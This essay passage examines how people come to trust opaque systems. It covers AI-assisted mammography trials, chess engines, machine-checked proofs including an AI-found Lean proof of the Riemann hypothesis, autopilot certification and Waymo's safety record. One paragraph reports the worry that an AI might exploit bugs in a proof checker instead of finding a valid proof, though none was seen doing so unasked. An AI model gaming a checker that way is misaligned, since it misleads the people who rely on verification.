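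After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Much of the rise was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous, which went from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but that increase was not statistically significant. PRAIM had not yet counted interval cancers.

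The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it to read examinations already labelled normal quickly and went back to their old system for harder ones, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The researchers corrected for the program's label and for which radiologists read the images, and several checks produced similar results. Still, only random assignment accounts for causes nobody has thought of.

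### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In both studies, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. But in September 2026, Vara obtained a CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU, for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, describes it as the first approval of its kind in breast screening. Vara estimates that about 97% of screening examinations are normal, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026). Any examination that isn't clearly normal still goes to at least one radiologist.

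PRAIM gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 examinations that the program had labelled normal, or about 100 per million women screened. That screening would have missed those cancers if nobody had read the images. The safety net led to about 780 diagnoses per million women in the AI group. When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, detection was still 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls were 15% lower.

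This was a calculation, not a trial, and it leaves out cancers that both the program and the radiologists missed. Radiologists may also have looked less carefully at images already labelled normal. They found cancer in 1 in 7,700 of these in the AI group and 1 in 4,300 in the comparison group. The gap could be due to chance, the choice of cases or misplaced trust in the label. The gains and losses also fall on different women. A woman whose cancer is missed with AI, but would have been seen by a radiologist without it, is worse off even if the screening programme as a whole finds more cancers.

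In September 2026, the US FDA cleared a program that helps radiologists detect and locate abnormalities on chest X-rays. It is reportedly one of the first based on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks (Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route usually doesn't require a randomised trial, so the evidence for a cleared product may be much weaker than the evidence from MASAI.

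The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to two programs that draft radiology reports. One is Aidoc's First Read, which writes preliminary reports on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026)). The other is from Harrison.ai, which announced the status in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Breakthrough status speeds up the FDA's review but doesn't allow a company to sell the product.

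### Why radiology asks for results more than reasons

Screening programmes learn much more about their mistakes than lenders do. A biopsy usually settles whether a suspicious spot is cancer, and many missed cancers appear within two years. Trials can also include women whose scans only the software flagged, because radiologists can act on its warnings and find out whether those warnings were correct.

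Patients also have less use for reasons here than loan applicants do, because a woman can't change her mammogram the way Ruth could pay down her debts. If the software wrongly flags her, the next step is an ultrasound or a biopsy, which checks the finding independently. She and the screening programme both want the right answer. Medicine has also long used treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands.

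This argument is weakest for software that clears women without a radiologist's review. A woman with a false "normal" result gets no further test and doesn't know she has anything to contest. Her protection depends almost entirely on how well the programme measures its missed cancers.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that, in addition to outcome evidence, developers should have to show what a model relies on before hospitals use it, because testing the model elsewhere may not expose a shortcut. But the available tools are imprecise. Zech and colleagues say this of heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a network, and heatmaps did not help Gichoya and colleagues explain how their networks recognised race. These tools have been more useful to developers looking for faults, as with the COVID-19 detectors, than they would be for explaining a result to a patient.

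In some respects, radiology requires more than a good average result. PRAIM reported results by age, breast density and screening round, and the detection rate was higher with AI in every group, though the difference was not always statistically significant. It did not report results by race, so its results can't resolve the concern that Gichoya and colleagues raised.

EU rules also require manufacturers to keep monitoring a product after approval, and Vara monitored its program's predictions live during PRAIM. Monitoring can reveal a shortcut that fails when a hospital buys a new scanner, as well as the effects of the manufacturer's own changes. Vara updated its software ten times during the study and replaced the underlying AI models three times.

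Finally, in radiology, a particular doctor is usually expected to answer for each reading. US rules require every mammogram report to name the physician who interpreted the images. When software clears a mammogram on its own, no physician has read it, so the hospital would have to decide who answers for a missed cancer. Eisemann and colleagues call for an assessment of the legal implications before AI-supported reading replaces reading by two radiologists.

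## Chess engines and computer proofs: answers that can be checked

A breast screening programme may wait two years to learn that its software missed a cancer, but some answers can be checked immediately. Anyone told that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can confirm it by multiplying, whether the factors came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. An answer is checkable in this sense when people can determine whether it is correct without knowing how it was found.

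Checking weakens some of the objections to the triage program. The ward code was dangerous because the hospital couldn't tell which predictions it had made wrong. If nurses could have checked each prediction before acting on it, the unreliable basis would only have led to some wasted checks, and the unfamiliar blood results would not have worried anyone. Checking would not make a forbidden basis acceptable, but the reasons behind a chess move rarely wrong anyone.

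Chess only partly fits the definition. If an engine reports a forced checkmate, a patient player can confirm it by trying every defence. But engines mostly rate one move as somewhat better than another, and players trust those ratings because of the engine's record of winning games.

### How engines choose a move

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It had lost to him 4–2 the year before, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*.

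Deep Blue combined search with evaluation. It searched through possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and evaluated the position at the end of each sequence by giving it a score, with higher scores better for White. Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between replies that lead to scores of +3 and −5. After the second, Black can choose between +1 and +0.5. Black will pick the lower score each time, so the first move is worth −5 and the second +0.5, and White should play the second.

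A chess position has about 40 legal moves, so looking two moves ahead for each side means examining 40⁴ lines, or about 2.6 million. A third move each brings the total to about 4 billion. Engines avoid most of this work with alpha-beta pruning. In the example, if the program examines the second move first and finds it is worth +0.5, it can drop the other move as soon as it finds the reply that leads to −5, because no other reply by Black could make that move the better choice.

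The Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* recounts that IBM drew on the grandmaster Joel Benjamin's knowledge of chess for Deep Blue's evaluation, and that the machine could then simulate millions of plays a second. Speed only partly explains its victory, although it is the usual explanation. After pruning, each extra turn of search multiplied Deep Blue's work by perhaps four or five. IBM doubled the machine's speed between the two matches, which would have let it look only about half a turn further ahead. Grandmasters who watched the rematch noticed a change in how it played different kinds of position, and better chess knowledge explains that change more easily than the extra half turn does.

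AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with the rules and no human chess knowledge. Given a position, its neural network estimates the likely result and assigns a probability to each legal move. The program played against itself and was rewarded only for winning. After its games, it adjusted the network to bring the estimate closer to the actual result and the probabilities closer to the moves that its search had preferred.

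Its search grows one line at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + cP√N/(1 + n)

Here Q is the average estimate from the n lines that have tried the move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of lines that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and N = 100, an obvious move with Q = 0.10 and P = 0.6, tried 80 times, gets about 0.17. An odd-looking move with Q = 0.05 and P = 0.1, tried three times, gets 0.30, so the search tries the odd move next. If that move keeps turning out badly, its total falls and the search turns to other moves.

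Older types of chess engine have since adopted learned evaluation. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, now uses a small neural network to score positions during a fast alpha-beta search.

### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, was unimpressed by how Deep Blue won. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of the field, a simple subject that could teach researchers general principles. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) complained that researchers had bred racing flies instead. Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, which he took as a measure of how little anyone understood about intelligence.

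Human chess players consider only a few promising moves, rule out a move because a similar one failed elsewhere, and treat the two sides of the board as partly separate problems. Programmers had mostly given up on making machines play this way because examining every move won more games.

*The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) illustrates the difference with an endgame. White wins by walking the king around a wall of blocked pawns and capturing one from behind. A person sees that Black's king has to stay close to another white pawn to stop it from becoming a queen, so Black's exact moves hardly matter. McCarthy gave the position to several programs at that year's computer championship, and all of them solved it by brute force in three to twenty seconds. If the white king had started further away, the plan would have taken more moves but would have been no harder for a person to find.

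McCarthy thought Go would expose the weakness of brute force, since a Go position can have up to 361 moves. He was partly right, because AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had to concentrate on a few promising moves. But it learned which ones from games, without anyone having to work out how people divide up the board.

The complaint had little bearing on whether anyone should use an engine. McCarthy wanted a theory of intelligence, and he never said that Deep Blue's moves were bad. Players wanted strong moves, which an engine could supply without such a theory. A player who distrusts a suggestion can try to refute it at home, and if she follows bad advice she loses only a game. McCarthy's proposed remedy was also meant for researchers. He suggested tournaments with severe limits on computing power, so that programmers would have to find better ideas.

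### Where chess did object

Computers did create a problem for one rule of chess. A player can claim a draw when each side has made fifty consecutive moves without a capture or a pawn move, which stops an opponent with no winning chances from playing on indefinitely. Computers showed that some endings can be won but need more than fifty such moves.

The proof comes from an endgame database, or tablebase. A program lists every legal arrangement of a few pieces and first marks those in which the player to move is checkmated. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach one of these, and as lost if every move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats this, working backwards, until it can add no more marks, and the remaining positions are draws. The moves often look random even to experts, but each entry follows from the entries one move away.

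FIDE, the international chess federation, was already making exceptions to the fifty-move rule before computers, because the Russian analyst Alexey Troitsky and others had found long wins by hand. In the 1980s Ken Thompson's chess computer Belle found many more.

| Year | FIDE's limit for endings known to need more than fifty moves |
|---|---|
| 1928 | Twice the number of moves the ending was thought to need |
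| 1952 | 100 moves, if the players agreed beforehand |
| 1984 | 100 moves in listed endings |
| 1989 | 75 moves in six listed endings |
| 1992 | 50 moves, with no exceptions |

Accounts differ on how long the 1989 list stayed in force, but by 2001 the limit was fifty moves in all positions. Computers kept finding longer wins, and by 2008 the record was 517 moves before the winning side could simplify to an easier ending.

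The fifty-move rule limits how long a person must defend, and a proof that the position is lost doesn't settle how long that should be. FIDE's reversal didn't come from doubt about the databases. At the 2024 World Rapid Championship, Hikaru Nakamura was one move from checkmating Alexander Donchenko when Donchenko claimed a draw. The arbiter counted exactly fifty moves and granted it. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, the international federation lets them claim a win based on a database once seven or fewer pieces remain, whatever the move count.

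The rules on chess engines are similarly split. FIDE forbids players to consult one during a game over the board, while the correspondence chess federation allows it. Suppose two players at a tournament find the same winning sacrifice, one by thinking and the other by checking an engine on a phone. The moves are equally good, but only the second player has cheated. Players must find their own moves because a tournament is supposed to measure their ability, but nobody requires an engine to find its moves the way a grandmaster would.

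### Can people learn what the engine knows?

If an engine's strength comes partly from knowledge that people lack, some of that knowledge might be teachable. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract new ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; later version in *PNAS*, 2025).

They represented an idea as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers for how strongly each unit is involved. They searched for the simplest direction that met a set of conditions, such as scoring higher along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along the lines it rejected. They kept a direction only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if it helped another program that didn't yet have the idea choose better moves. They then used each remaining direction to choose chess positions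 for puzzles.

The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new ones based on the same ideas. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

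In one puzzle, AlphaZero planned to push a pawn from in front of its own king, which chess teachers warn against. The grandmaster who studied the puzzle called the push "not natural". Before the lesson, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles on the same idea, and afterwards in two of four. Another idea, about valuing space over lost material, wasn't learned, as a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed it in a later one.

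Together the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The result is encouraging but small. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's help, the later puzzles may have been easier, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. "Correct" also meant agreeing with AlphaZero, so the experiment shows that grandmasters can learn to predict some of its choices better, but not necessarily that they play better as a result. Still, it suggests that people can become familiar with a machine's basis for its answers, even if it is unfamiliar at first.

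### Proofs too long for a referee

Mathematics is a harder case because, for most of its history, checking a proof was nearly the same as understanding it. A referee followed the argument line by line and, if it held, learned why the theorem was true.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. Many mathematicians were uneasy because no referee could work through the cases by hand, and the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof relied on something like an experiment. Others were more disappointed than doubtful, because a long list of cases gave them little idea why four colours are enough.

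Thomas Hales faced a more serious form of the first worry. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. The proof also depended on long computer calculations. After several years, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't certify all of it. The journal published it, and Hales set out to remove the remaining doubt with a formal proof.

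*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People write the proof in a language that a program called a proof assistant can read, and a small part of the program, the kernel, confirms every step. The four-colour theorem had a formal proof by 2005, according to MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics*. Hales and his collaborators finished a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2014.

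Formal proofs removed the doubt but not the disappointment. Hales seems content with that, since he values mathematics for its consistency and reliability.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Hales understood the argument he was formalising. The mathematicians behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also understood theirs, which Anthropic's AI formalised in September 2026. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that the formalisation followed a published 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument. For the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, the formal proof came before mathematicians understood the argument.

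On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It was 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean. His attempt at a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran past 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Verifying a major proof normally takes other mathematicians months, but verifying this one took a day.

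The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

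Checking the proof did not require anyone to know why the hypothesis is true. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers took about 28 minutes to check the whole proof.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a series of bugs that AI models helped uncover that year in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner had seen no AI do this unless asked, but he built a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. The communities used it on the Riemann proof.

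Even if nobody reads the proof, somebody who understands the Lean statement still has to compare it with the paper's theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns readers to test such code before relying on it. According to a passage from that post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), about 38 of 290 Lean files don't state their paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code proved the main result, but a reader who saw the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed it did.

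### What a demand for understanding protects

For some purposes a correct answer is enough. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and that the proof made all of them theorems at once, because they depended only on the hypothesis being true.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should also be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share its ideas. They say that anyone who accepts 17 million lines of code has to trust the checkers instead of following the proof and judging the theorem for themselves. The point about trust seems weak, because mathematicians can run several independent checkers themselves and already take most theorems outside their specialty on trust.

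Their stronger point is that a new method can help solve other problems, but only once someone can explain what it is. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have done this for at least one recent AI proof, of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering". No one has yet done the same for Alpöge's proof, so mathematicians have the theorem but can't apply its method to other problems.

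For 2027, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper to come with a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI tools now let people solve important open problems without understanding them, and that such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk or say what to study next.

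Authors may use AI for the research, and even for the slides, but a person has to give the explanation. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* lets reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. A paper with a correct and important theorem could therefore be rejected. Its author would be kept off the programme, but the theorem would still be available because STOC posts all submissions publicly.

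The video is also meant to limit the number of submissions, since making one takes more time than typing a prompt. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports requiring this extra effort but raises the concern that reviewers will mark down authors who aren't native speakers of English. The rules had limited success in keeping numbers down. Even with a cap of five papers per author, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years.

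STOC, like tournament chess, places its requirement on the person rather than the machine. A tournament player may not consult an engine, while a STOC author may let a machine do most of the work but must then learn what it did. This requirement protects people who attend to find ideas they can use, and it maintains a supply of researchers who can tell whether a formal statement matches its title.

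## Autopilots and driverless cars: failures too rare to count

Passengers can't check an automatic landing before they rely on it, as mathematicians can check a proof. A trial like the Swedish one in breast screening wouldn't show whether automatic landings are as safe as landings by pilots. In the early 1960s airliners had a fatal landing accident roughly once in a million landings, so a trial of 50,000 landings by each method would probably have recorded no deaths.

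When failures are this rare, regulators fall back on process assurance, which is trust based on how engineers specified, built and checked a system.

### A control loop instead of a pilot's eye

A pilot landing by hand watches the runway spread out in the windscreen, feels the aircraft sink, and eases the nose up when the view looks right. An autopilot uses a control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as height, and a computer repeatedly compares the aircraft's motion with a target and moves the controls in proportion to the difference.

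For the last few seconds of a landing, a simplified rule might be

target rate of descent = h/5 + 2

where h is the height of the wheels in feet and the rate is in feet per second. At 50 feet the target is 12 feet per second, at 25 feet it is 7, and at the runway it is 2. If the aircraft is sinking at 9 feet per second when it should be sinking at 7, the computer raises the nose a little. Without the added 2, the target would shrink towards zero as the aircraft got lower, and it would float along above the runway.

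A loop like this can land more consistently than a pilot, but it depends entirely on its measurements. In 2009 a faulty radio altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 near Amsterdam read minus 8 feet while the aircraft was almost 2,000 feet up. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The crew noticed too late, and nine people died.

### One accident in ten million landings

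After the Second World War, Britain's Blind Landing Experimental Unit set out to land aircraft in fog. Ferrier (2024) recounts in *Blind Faith* that engineers had fitted its test aircraft with radio altimeters and links to the autopilot by November 1945. In December 1962 the aviation minister told Parliament that the system had made over 10,000 safe landings (Hansard (1962)). Three years later a British European Airways Trident from Paris made the first automatic landing on a scheduled passenger flight, according to Airways.

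British regulators wanted no more than about one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, roughly ten times better than the safety record at the time. The 10,000 test landings couldn't show that the system met this target. Even if none had failed, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 3,300 landings, 3,000 times the target.

Engineers made up the difference by calculation. The Trident had three automatic control channels, and if one disagreed with the other two, they outvoted it. Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 hours, which a laboratory can measure, and only the last 30 seconds of the landing are critical. The chance that a given channel fails in those 30 seconds is about 1 in 120,000. The chance that two of the three fail is about

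3 × (1/120,000)² ≈ 1 in 4.8 billion

They also had to show that a working system would land the aircraft in the right place. Test landings gave the spread of touchdown points. If the sideways errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 feet, the aircraft would land more than 53 feet off the centre line about once in ten million attempts. Nobody had seen a landing that bad, so the estimate depended on the curve keeping its shape far beyond the data.

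Regulators set a target for the autopilot's results and did not require it to land the way a pilot does. But most of the evidence that it met the target came from an analysis of its mechanism.

### Why software broke the calculation

The Trident calculation works only if the channels fail independently. Three identical circuits rarely burn out in the same half-minute, but three copies of a program contain the same mistakes and will fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software also lacks the continuity that engineers rely on elsewhere. Engineers can infer that a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 35, but a program that gives the right answer for inputs of 30 and 40 may still fail at 35.

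For the most critical systems on airliners, aviation authorities ask for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would not need so strict a target, but a fleet of 1,000 flies about 100 million hours in 30 years. Over that time, a system that only just met the target would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe somewhere in the fleet, and each aircraft has many such systems.

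By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation for a target ten times stricter. A machine that met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and even with 10,000 machines on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. The program would therefore have to run for a billion hours without failing before the observer could give it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

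Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. For one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones can cause failures extremely rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

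Another idea was to have separate teams write different versions of a program and use the answer most versions gave. If each of three versions is wrong once in a million runs, and their mistakes are unrelated, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether mistakes are unrelated by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. They found far more shared failures than unrelated mistakes would have produced. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

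Butler and Finelli show how misleading it can be to assume that versions fail independently. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure, and engineers who assumed independence would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

### What DO-178 asks for

Airliners needed software anyway, so the industry wrote a standard for developing it, known as DO-178. It set no numerical target for software errors because the industry had no reliable method of estimating them. The current version, DO-178C, takes the same position on predicting software reliability, in a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Instead, developers must do and document a set amount of work, which depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Level A software, whose failure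 could bring down an aircraft, must meet 71 objectives, while software whose failure would not affect safety has none to meet.

Suppose a team is writing the program that raises an airliner's spoilers, the panels on the wings that destroy lift after touchdown. The team starts with written requirements. One is to raise the spoilers if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or the landing gear is carrying weight. Under the rule of traceability, the team must link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. It must also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes functions that nobody asked for. For 30 of the 71 objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

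The team then measures how much of the code its tests have exercised. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. The spoiler rule has three conditions and eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Armed | Wheels spinning | Weight on gear | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Rise |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay down |
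| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay down |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Rise |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in the weight on the gear. If a programmer typed "and" in place of "or", the program would fail tests 1 and 4.

This work finds mistakes, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that life-critical systems need formal mathematical validation, which is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it.

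### Learned systems don't fit

Suppose an aircraft uses a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. The developers chose a network because nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every kind of light and weather, so the training images have to serve as the requirement. No one can trace any of the network's millions of adjustable numbers to a purpose. Test coverage means almost nothing, because the program does the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows, and even a picture without a runway would run nearly every line of code.

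The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first detailed regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. EASA's approach, called learning assurance, moves much of the checking from the code to the data. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. They must also show that the model still performs properly once installed on the aircraft's hardware. Checks on where the data came from would probably have caught the COVID-19 detectors that learned to recognise the source of an X-ray.

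A 2024 roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use, and concentrates on the first kind. The FAA wants to start with lower-risk uses and build up experience. Neither document offers a settled way to approve a neural network whose failure alone could bring down an airliner.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

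Even for conventional software, process assurance is only as good as the top-level requirements. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle.

On October 29, 2018, a badly calibrated sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 repeatedly triggered MCAS until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. A false sensor reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people.

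The code met its requirements, but the safety assessment behind them contained errors. Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. That rating allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. During development Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail surface at one time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and important FAA staff didn't know. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. A team could have traced every line of MCAS to a requirement and tested it fully without discovering these problems.

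After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the problem. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The revised software, now in service, compares two sensors, and pilots can always overpower it.

### 275 million miles

Road deaths are common enough that counting them is almost practical. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how much driving it would take in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to cover

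3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. If the cars were really 20% safer than people, it would take about 11 billion miles to demonstrate it.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their test requires those miles to be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the death still counts because the human death rate includes crashes regardless of who caused them. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

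Injuries are frequent enough to compare now. Waymo publishes these rates per million miles, along with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo raised the human injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, its cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where they had 15 with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404.

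The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million earlier driverless miles. Its researchers first had to decide which company-reported crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to tell the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage varied by city, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Nobody could make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because companies don't have to publish their mileage.

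On city streets, then, Waymo has good evidence of better than outcome parity for injuries, and an encouraging but less certain record on deaths.

### Barred from the freeways

None of this evidence covers freeways. Waymo's human benchmark excludes them. The IIHS study did too, because Waymo wasn't operating on freeways during the study period, as Collision Repair Mag notes.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Six days earlier, three of the cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it.

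Waymo had already stopped freeway rides in May because of trouble with construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company described more than a dozen incursions in a federal recall filing in June and resumed freeway service later in the year. The company called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said the one on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions. After the ban, it also suspended driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

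A low crash rate doesn't resolve the DMV's concern, because people on foot may be working in a closed lane and cars on a freeway move fast. To measure the rate at which Waymo's cars hit road workers, regulators would have to wait for deaths. The incursions had also continued after Waymo tried to correct them. All the cars run the same software, so they share its weaknesses. The three cars that entered one closure seem to have made the same mistake, as three copies of a flight program would if given the same input.

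Analysts had noted that Waymo's safety record comes from city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Those maps are likely to be wrong at construction closures.

If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, some passengers who switch to human drivers because of the ban will be hurt in crashes that Waymo would have avoided. Nobody has published enough data to tell whether they are safer there. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV requires evidence that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, so a low crash rate alone won't be enough.

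### Safety cases and the law

A safety case organises such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Developers have since begun to write them for general AI models.

A safety case for driverless cars on freeways might start from the claim that they are at least as safe there as a careful driver. That claim depends on smaller ones, including that the cars recognise a closed lane in time to stay out of it. The developer would support the claim about closed lanes with simulations, track tests and supervised driving past real roadworks, and would list its assumptions, such as crews setting out cones in the usual way. A car that drives into a closure is evidence against that claim, even if it hits nothing. Waymo says it uses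 its safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and treats its crash statistics as a check afterwards.

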